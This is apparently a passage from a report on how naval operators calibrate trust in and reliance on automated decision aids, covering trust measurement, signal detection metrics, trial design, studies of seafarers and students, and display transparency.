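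To exercise real judgment when approving a recommendation, an officer needs at least one piece of evidence that the recommendation did not use, such as a report from another ship, a list of expected flights, or a sensor that picks up the radar in a missile's nose. The officer also needs time to look at that evidence, permission to refuse, and knowledge of whether the ship will act without an answer, which depends on the mode it is in.

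Approving a shot without checking might take an officer five seconds, but checking independent evidence first could take 20. On the earlier figures, the officer could have time to check two slow missiles but no fast ones. A captain could therefore order that, from 02:00 to 06:00, the software may fire by itself at anything that flies below 50 m and approaches faster than 400 m/s. Slower objects would need the tactical action officer's approval unless three or more arrived together. The software would hold fire in a marked corridor for returning helicopters, and the ship would return to manual control at 06:00 unless the captain renewed the order.

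## Measuring whether an operator's trust fits the system

The officer in the previous section's example rejected half of the wrong recommendations to fire and 2% of the right ones. Those rates were illustrative, and a navy that installs such an aid needs the actual rates. It can ask operators how much they trust the aid, record which advice they accept, or track what they look at. These methods measure different things, and a good result on one does not reliably predict a good result on the others.

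### Questionnaires, behaviour and eye movements

A questionnaire records the operator's trust as an attitude. Sheridan (2019) points out in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* that researchers have no agreed definition of that attitude and often confuse it with the machine's trustworthiness. In her dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) cites a count of more than 30 ways of measuring trust.

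On a typical trust scale, operators rate how much they agree or disagree with about a dozen statements. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of weather hazards in aviation, the researchers reversed the scores for five statements that expressed distrust, then averaged all 12. On a seven-point scale, a 2 for one of those five would become a 6. Participants reached the questionnaire through a link at the end of the experiment, and 27 of them never clicked it.

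Operators may have the same average trust score for different reasons. One may find the aid accurate but baffling, while another understands it well and has seen it fail. Webb and Hunt (2026) also warn in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that people interpret the same words differently. Ratings may partly reflect how pleasant the software is to use. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an Australian experiment with a recommender system, trust was strongly correlated with perceived usability.

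Behavioural measures record reliance directly, by tracking whether the operator accepts the aid's advice, how long that takes, and whether they switch the aid off. They don't show why the operator made that choice. An officer may accept a label after checking it, or because 16 seconds is too short to check anything.

Eye-tracking records how often and how long an operator looks at the aid or at the raw data, without interrupting the watch. People who trust automation more tend to look at it less. Patton puts the average correlation at −0.31, but this is based on only three correlations from two experiments, one with 35 participants and the other with six. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found the same tendency for trust based on the automation's performance,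 but not for trust based on how it worked or what it was for. Eye-tracking also doesn't show whether operators understand what they are looking at, and an officer who studies the radar picture may be checking the aid or simply following the contact.

### Why stated trust predicts reliance poorly

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust in automation and use of it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Patton's dissertation, which also reviews this question, gives a weighted average of 0.15. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in stated trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in how much people relied on the automation.

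The link was stronger in a simulated ship task. In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg's *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), psychology students used an aid that recommended which way to turn to avoid collisions. The correlation between trust and accepting advice was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Even 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in how often they accepted advice unexplained. The students rated their trust after the task, so some may have judged it by remembering how often they had followed the advice.

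Trust is a weak predictor of what operators do, partly because other things also influence them. In Patton's own experiments, including one where participants looked for hostile ships, people used automation more when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A watch officer who doubts the aid may still use it because they doubt their own judgment more.

Trust and reliance also respond differently when the system changes. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found nearly the reverse in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Their participants judged whether images contained more blue or orange squares, with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings,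 collected every ten trials, showed no significant change, while acceptance of the aid's advice followed its reliability. The effect was small, since the two groups' trends differed significantly but neither was significant alone. Because the two studies' results differ so much, a navy cannot use a fixed formula to predict reliance from trust ratings.

Trust ratings are still worth collecting, because a low rating can be a sign of a workload problem even when the operator is accepting the right advice. Patton argues that operators who must depend on an aid they distrust may feel more stress and monitor it more, which takes attention from their other tasks.

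### Separating judgment from willingness to accept

To measure whether reliance fits the system, researchers have to know which recommendations were right and count what the operator did with each one. Two rates summarise the counts:

- The *hit rate*, H, is the share of right advice that the operator accepts.
- The *false acceptance rate*, F, is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. It equals one minus the correct rejection rate.

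A high H means little disuse, and a low F means little misuse. But an operator can raise H by accepting more of everything, which also raises F. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people decide on uncertain evidence, distinguishes between an operator's willingness to accept advice and their ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to AI advice in this way.

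The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right advice looks sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong advice looks better than some right advice. The operator accepts whatever looks sounder than a personal threshold. Two formulas, given for example in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), describe the result:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

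c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. The curve is symmetrical, so z(0.16) is about −1.

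*Sensitivity*, d', is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice. It is zero if the operator accepts both equally often. *Bias*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative if the operator leans towards accepting advice and positive if the operator leans towards rejecting it.

Suppose an aid makes 200 recommendations, each time choosing between two plans, one right and one wrong. It chooses the right plan 160 times and the wrong plan 40 times. An operator who rejects its advice takes the other plan.

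| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 152 of 160 | 136 of 160 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| H and z(H) | 0.95 and 1.64 | 0.85 and 1.04 |
| F and z(F) | 0.60 and 0.25 | 0.20 and −0.84 |
| d' | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| c | −0.95 | −0.10 |
| Correct decisions | 168 (84%) | 168 (84%) |

Both operators decided correctly 84% of the time, slightly better than the aid alone, yet A accepted three times as much wrong advice as B. The problem doesn't show up in the share of all advice each accepted either, because A's 88% and B's 72% are both eight points from the aid's reliability of 80%.

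Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that overall accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16. They warn that it cannot show whether people relied on the right advice.

### What the mistakes cost

Whether A or B is the better watchkeeper depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the two plans are to engage a contact or hold fire, and all 200 recommendations were to engage. Accepting wrong advice then means firing at a harmless contact, and rejecting right advice means missing a threat. A misses eight threats and fires at 24 harmless contacts, while B misses 24 threats and fires at eight harmless contacts.

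| Cost of each mistake | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed threat 1, wrong engagement 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Missed threat 10, wrong engagement 1 | 104 | 248 |
| Missed threat 1, wrong engagement 10 | 248 | 104 |

A is preferable in the second row, which might describe a ship under missile attack with no civilians nearby, and B in the third, which might describe a patrol beside an airline route. The commander should set these weights before the trial, because afterwards someone could easily choose weights that favour a preferred system or crew.

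As in the previous section's example, the choice also depends on how often the aid is right. If it is right 99% of the time and H and F stay the same, B would be preferable only if a wrong engagement were about 25 times as bad as a missed threat.

All this reverses if every recommendation is to hold fire, because accepting wrong advice then means missing a threat. With an even mix of advice to engage and advice to hold fire, and the same H and F for both, A and B would each miss 16 threats and make 16 wrong engagements, so the consequences of their errors would not distinguish them. A trial therefore has to count the two kinds of advice separately. Operators may well treat them differently. Patton reports that false alarms make people slower to act on alerts, while missed targets make them less willing to accept that all is well when the system gives no alert.

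The costs also determine how willing an operator should be to accept advice, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Adding costs to the formula in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* gives:

best c = ln(R) / d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm. R is the number of wrong recommendations times the loss from accepting one, divided by the number of right recommendations times the loss from rejecting one.

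If both mistakes are equally harmful, R is 40/160, or 0.25. The best c is then about −1.00 for A and −0.74 for B. A is close to the best value, so accepting more or less advice would not help. A needs better evidence or more practice at spotting wrong advice. B is too cautious and could reach about 88% correct by accepting more advice. B's present threshold would be right if accepting wrong advice were about 3.3 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

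### What the operator would have done alone

A high d' may belong to an operator who is good at the task and mostly ignores the aid. Suppose A and B would each choose the right plan 80% of the time without help, whether or not the aid is right, and that neither abandons an answer the aid agrees with. Their results then break down as follows:

| When the operator and the aid disagree | Operator A | Operator B |
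|---|---|---|
| Aid right: operator switches to its advice | 24 of 32 (75%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Aid wrong: operator keeps own answer | 16 of 32 (50%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |

The aid corrected 24 of A's mistakes but caused 16 new ones, while it corrected eight of B's and caused none. Both made eight more correct decisions than they would have alone, but B ignored three-quarters of the useful corrections. Raees and Papangelis call the share in the first row *relative AI reliance* and the share in the second *relative self-reliance*.

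To calculate these shares, researchers have to record the operator's own answer before showing the advice, as most of the studies in that review did. But an officer with 16 seconds may not have time to answer twice, and Holland and colleagues suspect that answering first may alter how people see the advice. Where recording a first answer isn't practical, a second group can do the same task without the aid. *Beyond AI advice* uses such a comparison to estimate how often people accepted advice.

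### Checking each situation separately

Calibrated trust has to follow the aid's reliability, which varies with the situation, so a trial has to measure trust separately in different situations. Rough seas make a ship's heading harder to predict, clutter hides small boats, and jamming can corrupt positions while the display looks normal.

An average can hide a dangerous failure to adjust trust when conditions change. B's false acceptance rate of 20% could come from accepting none of 30 wrong recommendations in clear conditions and eight of ten under enemy jamming.

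An operator who adjusts trust to the conditions can still make poor decisions. Suppose the aid is right 95 times out of 100 in calm water and 65 times out of 100 in heavy clutter. Operator C accepts 95% of its advice in calm water and 65% in clutter, but can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching. Averaged over the two conditions, C decides correctly 72.5% of the time, whereas accepting everything would have given 80%. Combining the two conditions also gives C a d' of about 0.46, although C's d' is zero in each condition.

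Trust ratings can mislead in the same way. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, trust in the system had a correlation of 0.43 with agreement with it across all participants. The correlation was negative within each of the three groups whose results the study lists, though in one group it could easily have been due to chance.

Measuring each combination of conditions separately takes a lot of data. Three sea states, two levels of clutter, and jamming on or off make 12 combinations. Collecting 40 wrong recommendations in each, at the example's error rate of 20%, would require 2,400 recommendations in total. At one every 30 seconds, that would take a single operator 20 hours. A navy will have to choose the few combinations where it most expects to depend on the aid, or where the aid is most likely to fail.

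### Why a trial needs wrong advice

If the aid is always right, there is no wrong advice to accept or reject, so F is undefined and neither d' nor c can be calculated. In such a trial, A would score 95%, B would score 85%, and someone who always pressed "accept" without looking would score 100%.

In the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, each participant received eight incorrect turn recommendations: five on the 12 difficult problems, three on the 11 moderate ones and none on the nine easy ones. This is realistic, because a real aid would make more errors on hard problems. But the results can't show whether participants would have caught an error on an easy problem, where they had least reason to expect one.

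Individual scores are unreliable when they are based on few recommendations. With three wrong recommendations, F can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. At 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, which turns 0 out of 3 into 0.5 out of 4, or 12.5%. The adjusted score is still unreliable because it is based on only three recommendations. With 40 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for F is about 45–74% for A and 10–35% for B, so the example does distinguish A from B.

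The errors in a trial also have to resemble those the aid makes in service. If its usual mistake is to label a militia vessel as a fishing boat with high confidence, a trial in which it labels tankers as buoys will overstate how well operators catch its errors.

The error rate is harder to reproduce. An aid that is wrong 1% of the time would need 4,000 recommendations to produce 40 errors. Researchers can raise the rate, but operators who keep seeing errors will probably become more suspicious, which changes c. In principle d' should stay the same. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* reports this result from an experiment in which cues indicated which of two patterns was more likely. But participants in that experiment didn't spend hours watching a system that is nearly always right. Operators who do may stop checking altogether, and d' may fall too. A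 trial with extra errors therefore also needs at least one long session at the expected error rate.

### The minimum a trial should report

- The number of right and wrong recommendations in each situation, separately for each kind of advice, such as engaging or holding fire.
- How many of each the operators accepted, with H, F, d' and c for each operator, and confidence intervals for H and F.
- How often the aid was right by itself and how often the operators were right without it, preferably with their own answers recorded before the advice.
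- The time each decision took and whether the operator looked at evidence the aid had not used, from eye-tracking or a log of the displays they opened.
- Trust ratings on a named scale, with the times at which operators gave them, reported separately from reliance.
- The cost assigned to each kind of mistake before the trial, and the total for each operator.
- Who the operators were, what they had been told about the aid's reliability, and how the trial's error rate compared with the one expected in service.

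If a trial can publish only one table, it should show how many times operators accepted and rejected right advice, and how many times they accepted and rejected wrong advice, in each situation. Navies that weigh the two kinds of error differently can then work out which operator or aid they would prefer.

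## How well operators judge machine advice

Few published studies of working sailors report the counts of accepted and rejected advice called for in the previous section. Most record what sailors think of an aid. The counts come mainly from students at computers, so a navy has to combine sailors' opinions with data on the behaviour of people who mostly don't know the sea.

### The Antwerp survey

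*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports a Belgian team's survey of seafarers about software that advises on avoiding collisions. The team ran the survey online between December 2025 and mid-April 2026 and sent it to students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy. They called the software a "maritime assistant", partly to avoid putting people off. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who gave their time at sea had more than six years.

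Each participant played the master of a ship whose watch officer had called too late about a vessel passing close. The first scenario was a close encounter with a clear rule for what to do. Participants studied still images of the electronic chart and the traffic display, then wrote down what concerned them and what they would do. They then saw the same images with the assistant's decision and a score for how much speed and rudder had influenced that decision. The second scenario was ambiguous, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers in advance and did not use a working system.

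After each scenario, participants rated 11 statements about trust on a five-point scale. Their trust did not differ significantly between the clear scenario and the ambiguous one. (The article gives the p value as 0.936, but prints the same number for the questionnaire's internal consistency in the second scenario, so one of them may be a misprint.) Participants generally disagreed that the assistant was unreliable, deceptive or suspicious (median 2), and were neutral on the favourable statements (median 3). They also generally disagreed with the statement "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" (median 2), though their answers shifted slightly towards agreement in the ambiguous scenario.

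The survey measured seafarers' attitudes to an assistant that was always correct, so it does not show whether they would have caught a wrong one. Nor does it show that they fail to adjust their trust to the situation or that they ignore advice. The assistant performed equally well in both scenarios, so there was no drop in performance that should have lowered their trust. Participants' own assessments also generally matched the answers that the researchers expected, and someone who has already chosen the right manoeuvre has no reason to change it when the assistant recommends the same one.

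Trust did not differ significantly by age or sea experience either, but some groups had as few as five people. In the ambiguous scenario, the difference between age groups was close to significant (p = 0.062), so a larger survey might show a significant difference there.

### Right and wrong advice in a collision task

The student experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, whose trust ratings appear in the previous section, did include wrong advice. They were laboratory approximations of bridge work, in which students used their own computers for about 45 minutes. In each experiment, the aid recommended a turn on 32 problems and staying on course on eight others. Students knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

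| Turn recommendations | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 56 |
| Right recommendations | 28 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Right advice accepted | 72% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 68% | 57% |
| d' calculated from these rates | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correct decisions, if every wrong recommendation rejected counts as correct | 67% | 67% |
| Correct decisions from accepting everything | 87.5% | 75% |

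In the first experiment, students accepted less than three-quarters of the right advice and about two-thirds of the wrong advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Persuading them to trust the aid more would have made them accept more of both, so they needed some way to tell good advice from bad.

In the second experiment the difference was significant, so students sometimes recognised an error. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. Pharmer and colleagues report that students accepted wrong advice 57% of the time overall, but 46% of the time for left turns and 54% for right turns, which cannot average 57%.

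In the first experiment, students who rejected a correct recommendation passed closer to the other ship, at an average distance of 32 pixels on the screen, compared with 61 for those who accepted it.

Students also judged the advice by a rule they had just learned, which was to turn right and pass behind the other ship. In the first experiment, they accepted 82% of the correct advice to turn right but only 61% of the correct advice to turn left. Checking advice against the rule is sensible, and a navigator would do it too. The check fails when the situation justifies an exception or when wrong advice happens to follow the rule.

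### Learning how reliable a system is

People rely more on better systems, but earlier research that Pharmer and colleagues review found that reliance rises more slowly than reliability justifies, so people fall further short of the ideal as the system improves. A rule of thumb for poor systems is that an aid helps if it is right more than about 70% of the time and hinders below that. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that this threshold is an average across very different studies and needs more testing before anyone applies it to identifying targets.

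Operators can respond to a system's reliability only if they have some idea of how reliable it is. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between the sensitivity and the calibration of people's estimates. Someone who guesses 60% for a system that is right 80% of the time, and 75% for one that is right 95% of the time, is sensitive to the difference between them but poorly calibrated, because both guesses are too low.

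The simplest way to help operators judge a machine's advice is to tell them how reliable it is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with a simulated device for preventing friendly fire, and Bryant (2009) summarises their work in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence report. The real device sends a laser signal from a soldier's rifle, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

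Participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the device was. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to use it, but their belief about its reliability was not closely related to how much they used it. Even so, telling participants the true reliability led them to trust and rely on the device appropriately.

This is also a laboratory analogue, set on land, but ships have the same problem with contacts that broadcast no identity. The difficulty is knowing which figure to disclose. Suppose a patrol meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and one friendly transponder in ten has failed. Of the 55 people who don't reply, 50 are enemies, or 91%. If the patrol meets ten enemies and 90 friends instead, only ten of the 19 who don't reply are enemies, or 53%. The device works equally well in both cases. An operator who learned the first figure in training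 would be dangerously wrong on the second patrol, so the disclosed figure has to come from conditions like those of the current patrol.

Other kinds of feedback may not help. In the Australian study *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback meant to calibrate participants' trust did not make their use of the automation more accurate.

### Early errors and visible errors

An operator who hasn't been told how reliable a system is has to learn by watching it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three laboratory studies in which university students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students initially considered the automated aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

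If first errors have this effect, operators' opinions of an aid will depend heavily on luck. Suppose several crews use the same aid, which is right 95% of the time. About 23% of operators will see at least one error in the first five recommendations, while 36% will see none in the first 20. The first group may dismiss a good aid and the second may think it never fails, because both are judging from too few recommendations.

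It is less clear whether early errors do lasting harm. In the coloured-squares experiment by Holland and colleagues, participants accepted the aid's advice more often when its reliability rose and less often when it fell, so those who started with a poor aid did not reject it permanently. But the trials followed each other quickly in a single session, whereas a sonar operator who switches off an aid after a bad first night will not see whether it improves.

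Operators also notice some errors more easily than others. Designers of software that searches sonar images for mines usually set it to flag anything suspicious, because a missed mine can sink a ship. Knocton (2020), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, notes that the resulting false alarms tend to reduce operators' trust and reliance. The crew learns of a false alarm when a diver finds a rock, but a missed mine may stay hidden for the rest of the operation. The crew may therefore underestimate how well the software rejects rocks and overestimate how well it finds mines.

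The number of false alarms also depends on how rare mines are. Suppose a search area has ten mines and 990 harmless objects, and the software correctly classifies 90% of each. It flags nine mines and 99 harmless objects, so 11 out of 12 alarms are false. An operator is right to expect that any given alarm is probably false, but this expectation does harm if it makes them stop looking at the images properly.

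### Workload and time pressure

A difficult task can make people rely on a machine aid more or less. They may depend on it more because they find the task hard, even when they would do better alone. Christopher Wickens and a colleague compared this to clinging to a concrete life preserver. But the aid may also make more mistakes on difficult problems, and people who notice them may stop following its advice.

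In the second collision experiment, students accepted 81% of the aid's advice on easy problems and 73% on moderate ones, and were least likely to accept it on difficult ones. The aid was correct on 100% of the easy problems, 73% of the moderate ones and 58% of the difficult ones, so students were right to become more cautious as the problems got harder, but they were still too cautious on the easy ones. Because difficulty and accuracy changed together, the experiment can't show how students would have responded to an aid that stayed accurate on hard problems.

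Having too much to do is different from having a difficult task. The simulator tests by Veitch and colleagues, described earlier, included extra vessels and time pressure, but they measured how well people intervened, not which advice they accepted.

Suppose an operator receives 120 labels in an hour, 12 of them wrong, and has time to check 60 thoroughly. If the operator picks 60 at random, they will find about six errors and accept the other 114 labels. If ten of the errors are among 60 contacts in heavy clutter, and the operator checks those instead, they will find ten errors and accept 110 labels. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates, 95% and 92%, would hardly notice that the second approach let through two errors instead of about six.

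Under time pressure, calibration depends mostly on choosing what to check. Minehunting researchers have tried building this choice into the system. *Human in the Loop for Autonomous Underwater Threat Recognition* (2019) used sonar images from real mine-countermeasures exercises off Belgium, with expert operators and classification software. The researchers mapped how hard it was to recognise objects on each part of the seabed, then used the map to divide the images between the operators and the software. Operators therefore don't have to decide whether to trust the software on each image, but the team depends on the map being right.

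### The stakes

Students in experiments lose little by accepting bad advice, which can change what they pay attention to and may keep them from learning how reliable a system is. In an experiment by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, the last from the US Naval Research Laboratory, participants responded to how often an alarm sounded and ignored how the automation behaved. The researchers' model suggested that this happened because the rewards were simple and trusting the automation carried no explicit penalty.

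Higher stakes do not necessarily improve judgment. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant summarises, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. Before some patrols, they read that there was a general threat. On those patrols they reported more hostile soldiers and were marginally more likely to misidentify friendly or neutral ones, but were not significantly better at identifying real enemies. In the terms of the previous section, the warning mainly changed their bias.

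The reservists' task did not involve machine advice, but the result suggests that a crew expecting an attack may readily accept a decision aid's wrong "hostile" label and question a correct "neutral" one. The crew could accept the aid's advice as often as before, on average, while its errors became much more dangerous.

Sonar operators have long had to weigh such consequences without an aid. A false report may send a helicopter to investigate a whale, while failing to report a contact may let a submarine through. Wylie and Mackie (1972) examined how the operational situation affected which contacts sonar operators reported in *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, published by the Office of Naval Research. A trial that records only whether the operator agreed with the software would miss this influence.

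### Expertise

Experts have more to compare advice with, and they also need it less. Suppose there are two possible manoeuvres, the aid chooses the right one 87.5% of the time, as in the first collision experiment, and its errors are independent of the operator's. When a student who is right 60% of the time alone disagrees with the aid, the aid is right in 82% of cases, so the student should usually accept its choice, and rejecting it would be disuse. A navigator who is right 95% of the time should usually reject the same recommendation, because the aid is right in only 27% of their disagreements.

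Reports that minehunters resist automation are hard to interpret. According to *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), operators in mine warfare still hardly accept automatic target recognition, even though it performs nearly as well as human experts. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, the software is right 88% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software would be right 45% of the time, so an expert who always overruled it would be right slightly more often than one who always deferred to it.

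Overruling the machine automatically still wastes information. If the expert and the machine are both right that often and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 20% of images, and the expert is wrong on almost half of those. Those images are worth a second look or a check with another sensor. This benefit shrinks if both misread the same patch of murky seabed, because they will then agree on the wrong answer and nobody will look again.

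There is little direct evidence that experience makes operators better at judging when to rely on machine advice. The Antwerp survey measured only attitudes, and the simulator tests by Veitch and colleagues found no overall advantage for trained navigators over gamers. Experience probably helps when the operator can see something the software missed, such as a fishing boat's nets. It would help much less when a corrupted position looks normal on every screen.

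### Rank and the rest of the team

The seafarers in Antwerp worried mostly about junior officers. In their written comments, some expected the assistant to give young watchkeepers confidence in the safest decision. Others feared that juniors would never learn to judge traffic, and one wrote that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself". Both effects could occur if junior officers feel reassured whenever the assistant's advice matches their own judgement, because they would also feel reassured when both were wrong.

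These are experienced people's predictions about their colleagues, which may be accurate but are not observations. Jirak and colleagues did not compare how captains and junior officers handled wrong advice.

A ship's hierarchy could also make one software assessment look like the judgment of several people. Suppose the software labels a contact hostile, the operator accepts the label and reports "hostile contact", and the tactical action officer repeats the report to the captain. Two people have passed on the label, but neither has added any evidence. It would help if the operator reported the source as well as the label, as in "software assesses hostile, not confirmed by camera".

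Good advice can also be wasted when the officer with the authority to act on it doubts it. CIMSEC's *Trustable AI*, an article from an American forum on maritime security, raises the concern that lack of trust could make a tactical action officer hesitate to act on a report of a real threat. An operator could then judge the machine correctly and still achieve nothing. Measuring each person's reliance separately would not reveal this, so a trial also needs to record what the captain or tactical action officer finally ordered.

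### Distrust and overtrust

Sailors may trust machines too much, although people who work on naval AI often describe the opposite problem. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* uses the example of drivers who took risks because they thought their car's automation didn't need monitoring, and suggests that the military should monitor operators' performance as well as the AI's. Driving is only loosely comparable to naval operations, but a sailor could plausibly make the same mistake on a quiet night watch.

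The Antwerp results give little support to the claim that sailors generally distrust machines. Participants tended to reject the unfavourable statements about the assistant and were neutral on the favourable ones. Many of their concerns were about other people relying on it too much. Even if a sailor said they distrusted a machine, that would not show that they reject its advice, because trust ratings predict reliance only weakly.

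Operators are most likely to distrust machine advice when they are skilled, have time to check it and regularly see false alarms. Minehunting meets all three conditions. Operators can look at a sonar image again, and each false alarm leads to a dive or another pass with a vehicle. Rejecting some alarms is sensible, as the calculation for experts shows, but it becomes disuse when operators stop considering alarms they could have checked.

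Operators are more likely to overtrust a system when they have other work to do, the system is nearly always right and its mistakes look plausible. A USV's supervisor may see hundreds of correct labels before a wrong one, and may not find out that it was wrong. The failures that participants missed in the submarine task had some of these features.

The same crew can therefore distrust its mine-detection software and trust its collision-avoidance software too much. It can also do both with one system, as the students did. A navy that assumes its sailors generally trust machines too little may run a campaign to raise trust, and so increase misuse where sailors already trust the software too much.

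### From students to a watch at sea

*Trusted Partners*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that most research on trust concerns traditional automation and expert systems, with notably less on AI or autonomous systems. Defence research has also focused more on building features such as transparency into the technology than on studying trust in human-machine teams directly. The experiments with students are therefore often the best evidence available on reliance, though their conditions differ from a real watch in several ways.

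| Student collision experiments | Watch at sea | Probable effect at sea |
|---|---|---|
| About 45 minutes | Hours at a time, for months | Less checking as the system becomes familiar |
| One turn recommendation in eight, or one in four, was wrong | A useful system would probably err less often | More acceptance, including of wrong advice |
| A score after every problem | The right answer often stays unknown | Slower and more biased learning |
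| Two steering rules, just learned | Years of practice with the full rules | Better detection of bad manoeuvres, but perhaps more refusal of unusual good ones |
| Course credit | Lives, the ship and a career | More care, or a stronger bias towards the error that seems less costly |

Testing serving personnel does not always show how well operators judge machine advice. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 undergraduates with 29 military participants when a human adviser and an automated one disagreed. The undergraduates' average age was 19 and the military group's was 38, so any difference between them could come from military experience, age or both. A group of 29 is too small to separate the two reliably.

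A second combat-identification experiment in Bryant's summary examined differences between simulated devices and real prototypes, such as how the user switches the device on and what form its answer takes. These differences changed participants' trust in the device but generally not their reliance on it. Trust ratings from a mock-up are therefore a poor guide to ratings of the finished product, though reliance may carry over better.

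The students' acceptance rates should not be used as estimates for a ship's crew, because a navigator would probably solve the collision problems better alone, which changes how much advice they ought to accept. Crews are more likely to share the students' pattern of rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice, because it comes partly from a lack of evidence to tell the two apart. An experienced officer who lacks independent evidence, or the time to check it, has the same problem.

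## Explaining the system to the operator

An officer who can't tell good advice from bad needs more evidence, and some of it is in the software that produced the advice. To make a recommendation, the software calculates distances, applies rules and discards alternatives. Designers can display some of these steps. *Transparency* is how fully a display shows a system's goals, reasoning and predicted results.

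Navigators who work with automation every day have a practical use for explanations of its behaviour. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports interviews aboard Korsvika and Vikhammer, two ships that can dock themselves. The navigators described moving from steering by hand to a "backup" role. They valued the system's ability to dock in fog, but one complained that it could "do weird things". When that happens, the navigator has to decide quickly whether the system has failed or is reacting to something they haven't noticed.

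### What a display can show

Military researchers commonly use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. "Agent" here means the software. The model has three levels, which roughly follow the three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the system's aims and proposed action, Level 2 covers the reasons for that action, and Level 3 covers the predicted results and how uncertain they are. A Level 3 display normally includes the information from Levels 1 and 2.

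In an invented example, a ship is heading north at 12 knots. Contact 14, another ship, is 5.9 nautical miles away, 42 degrees off the starboard bow, and heading west at 12 knots. The software recommends turning 30 degrees to the right.

| Level | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| 1. Aims | Avoid contact 14. Turn right to 030. |
| 2. Reasons | On present courses, contact 14 will pass 0.3 miles away in 21 minutes. The captain's minimum is 1 mile. It is crossing from the right, so this ship must give way and should avoid crossing ahead of it. |
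| 3. Expected results | After the turn, the closest approach will be 1.8 miles, in 16 minutes. The contact's speed may be anywhere from 10 to 14 knots, which would make the distance 1.5 to 2.1 miles. |

With Level 1 alone, the officer can only obey or refuse. Level 2 lets them check the predicted distance against the radar and the rule against their training. Level 3 also lets them monitor whether the turn is working as predicted. If the distance is shrinking towards one mile instead of 1.8, either the contact has changed course or the software was wrong.

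The speed range in the table shows that an input is uncertain. A display could instead give a confidence figure for the whole recommendation, such as 90%. An officer who sees the range must still work out whether the uncertainty matters. The confidence figure gives an overall answer, but it doesn't show the officer where to look for a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to show this information on a navigation chart. A display can colour each contact on a five-step scale from no hazard to extreme danger, name the collision rule the software applied, or shade the directions in which the ship has room to manoeuvre. They also warn that most guidelines for improving trust and transparency are based on subjective experience rather than experiments.

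### Choosing between two vehicles

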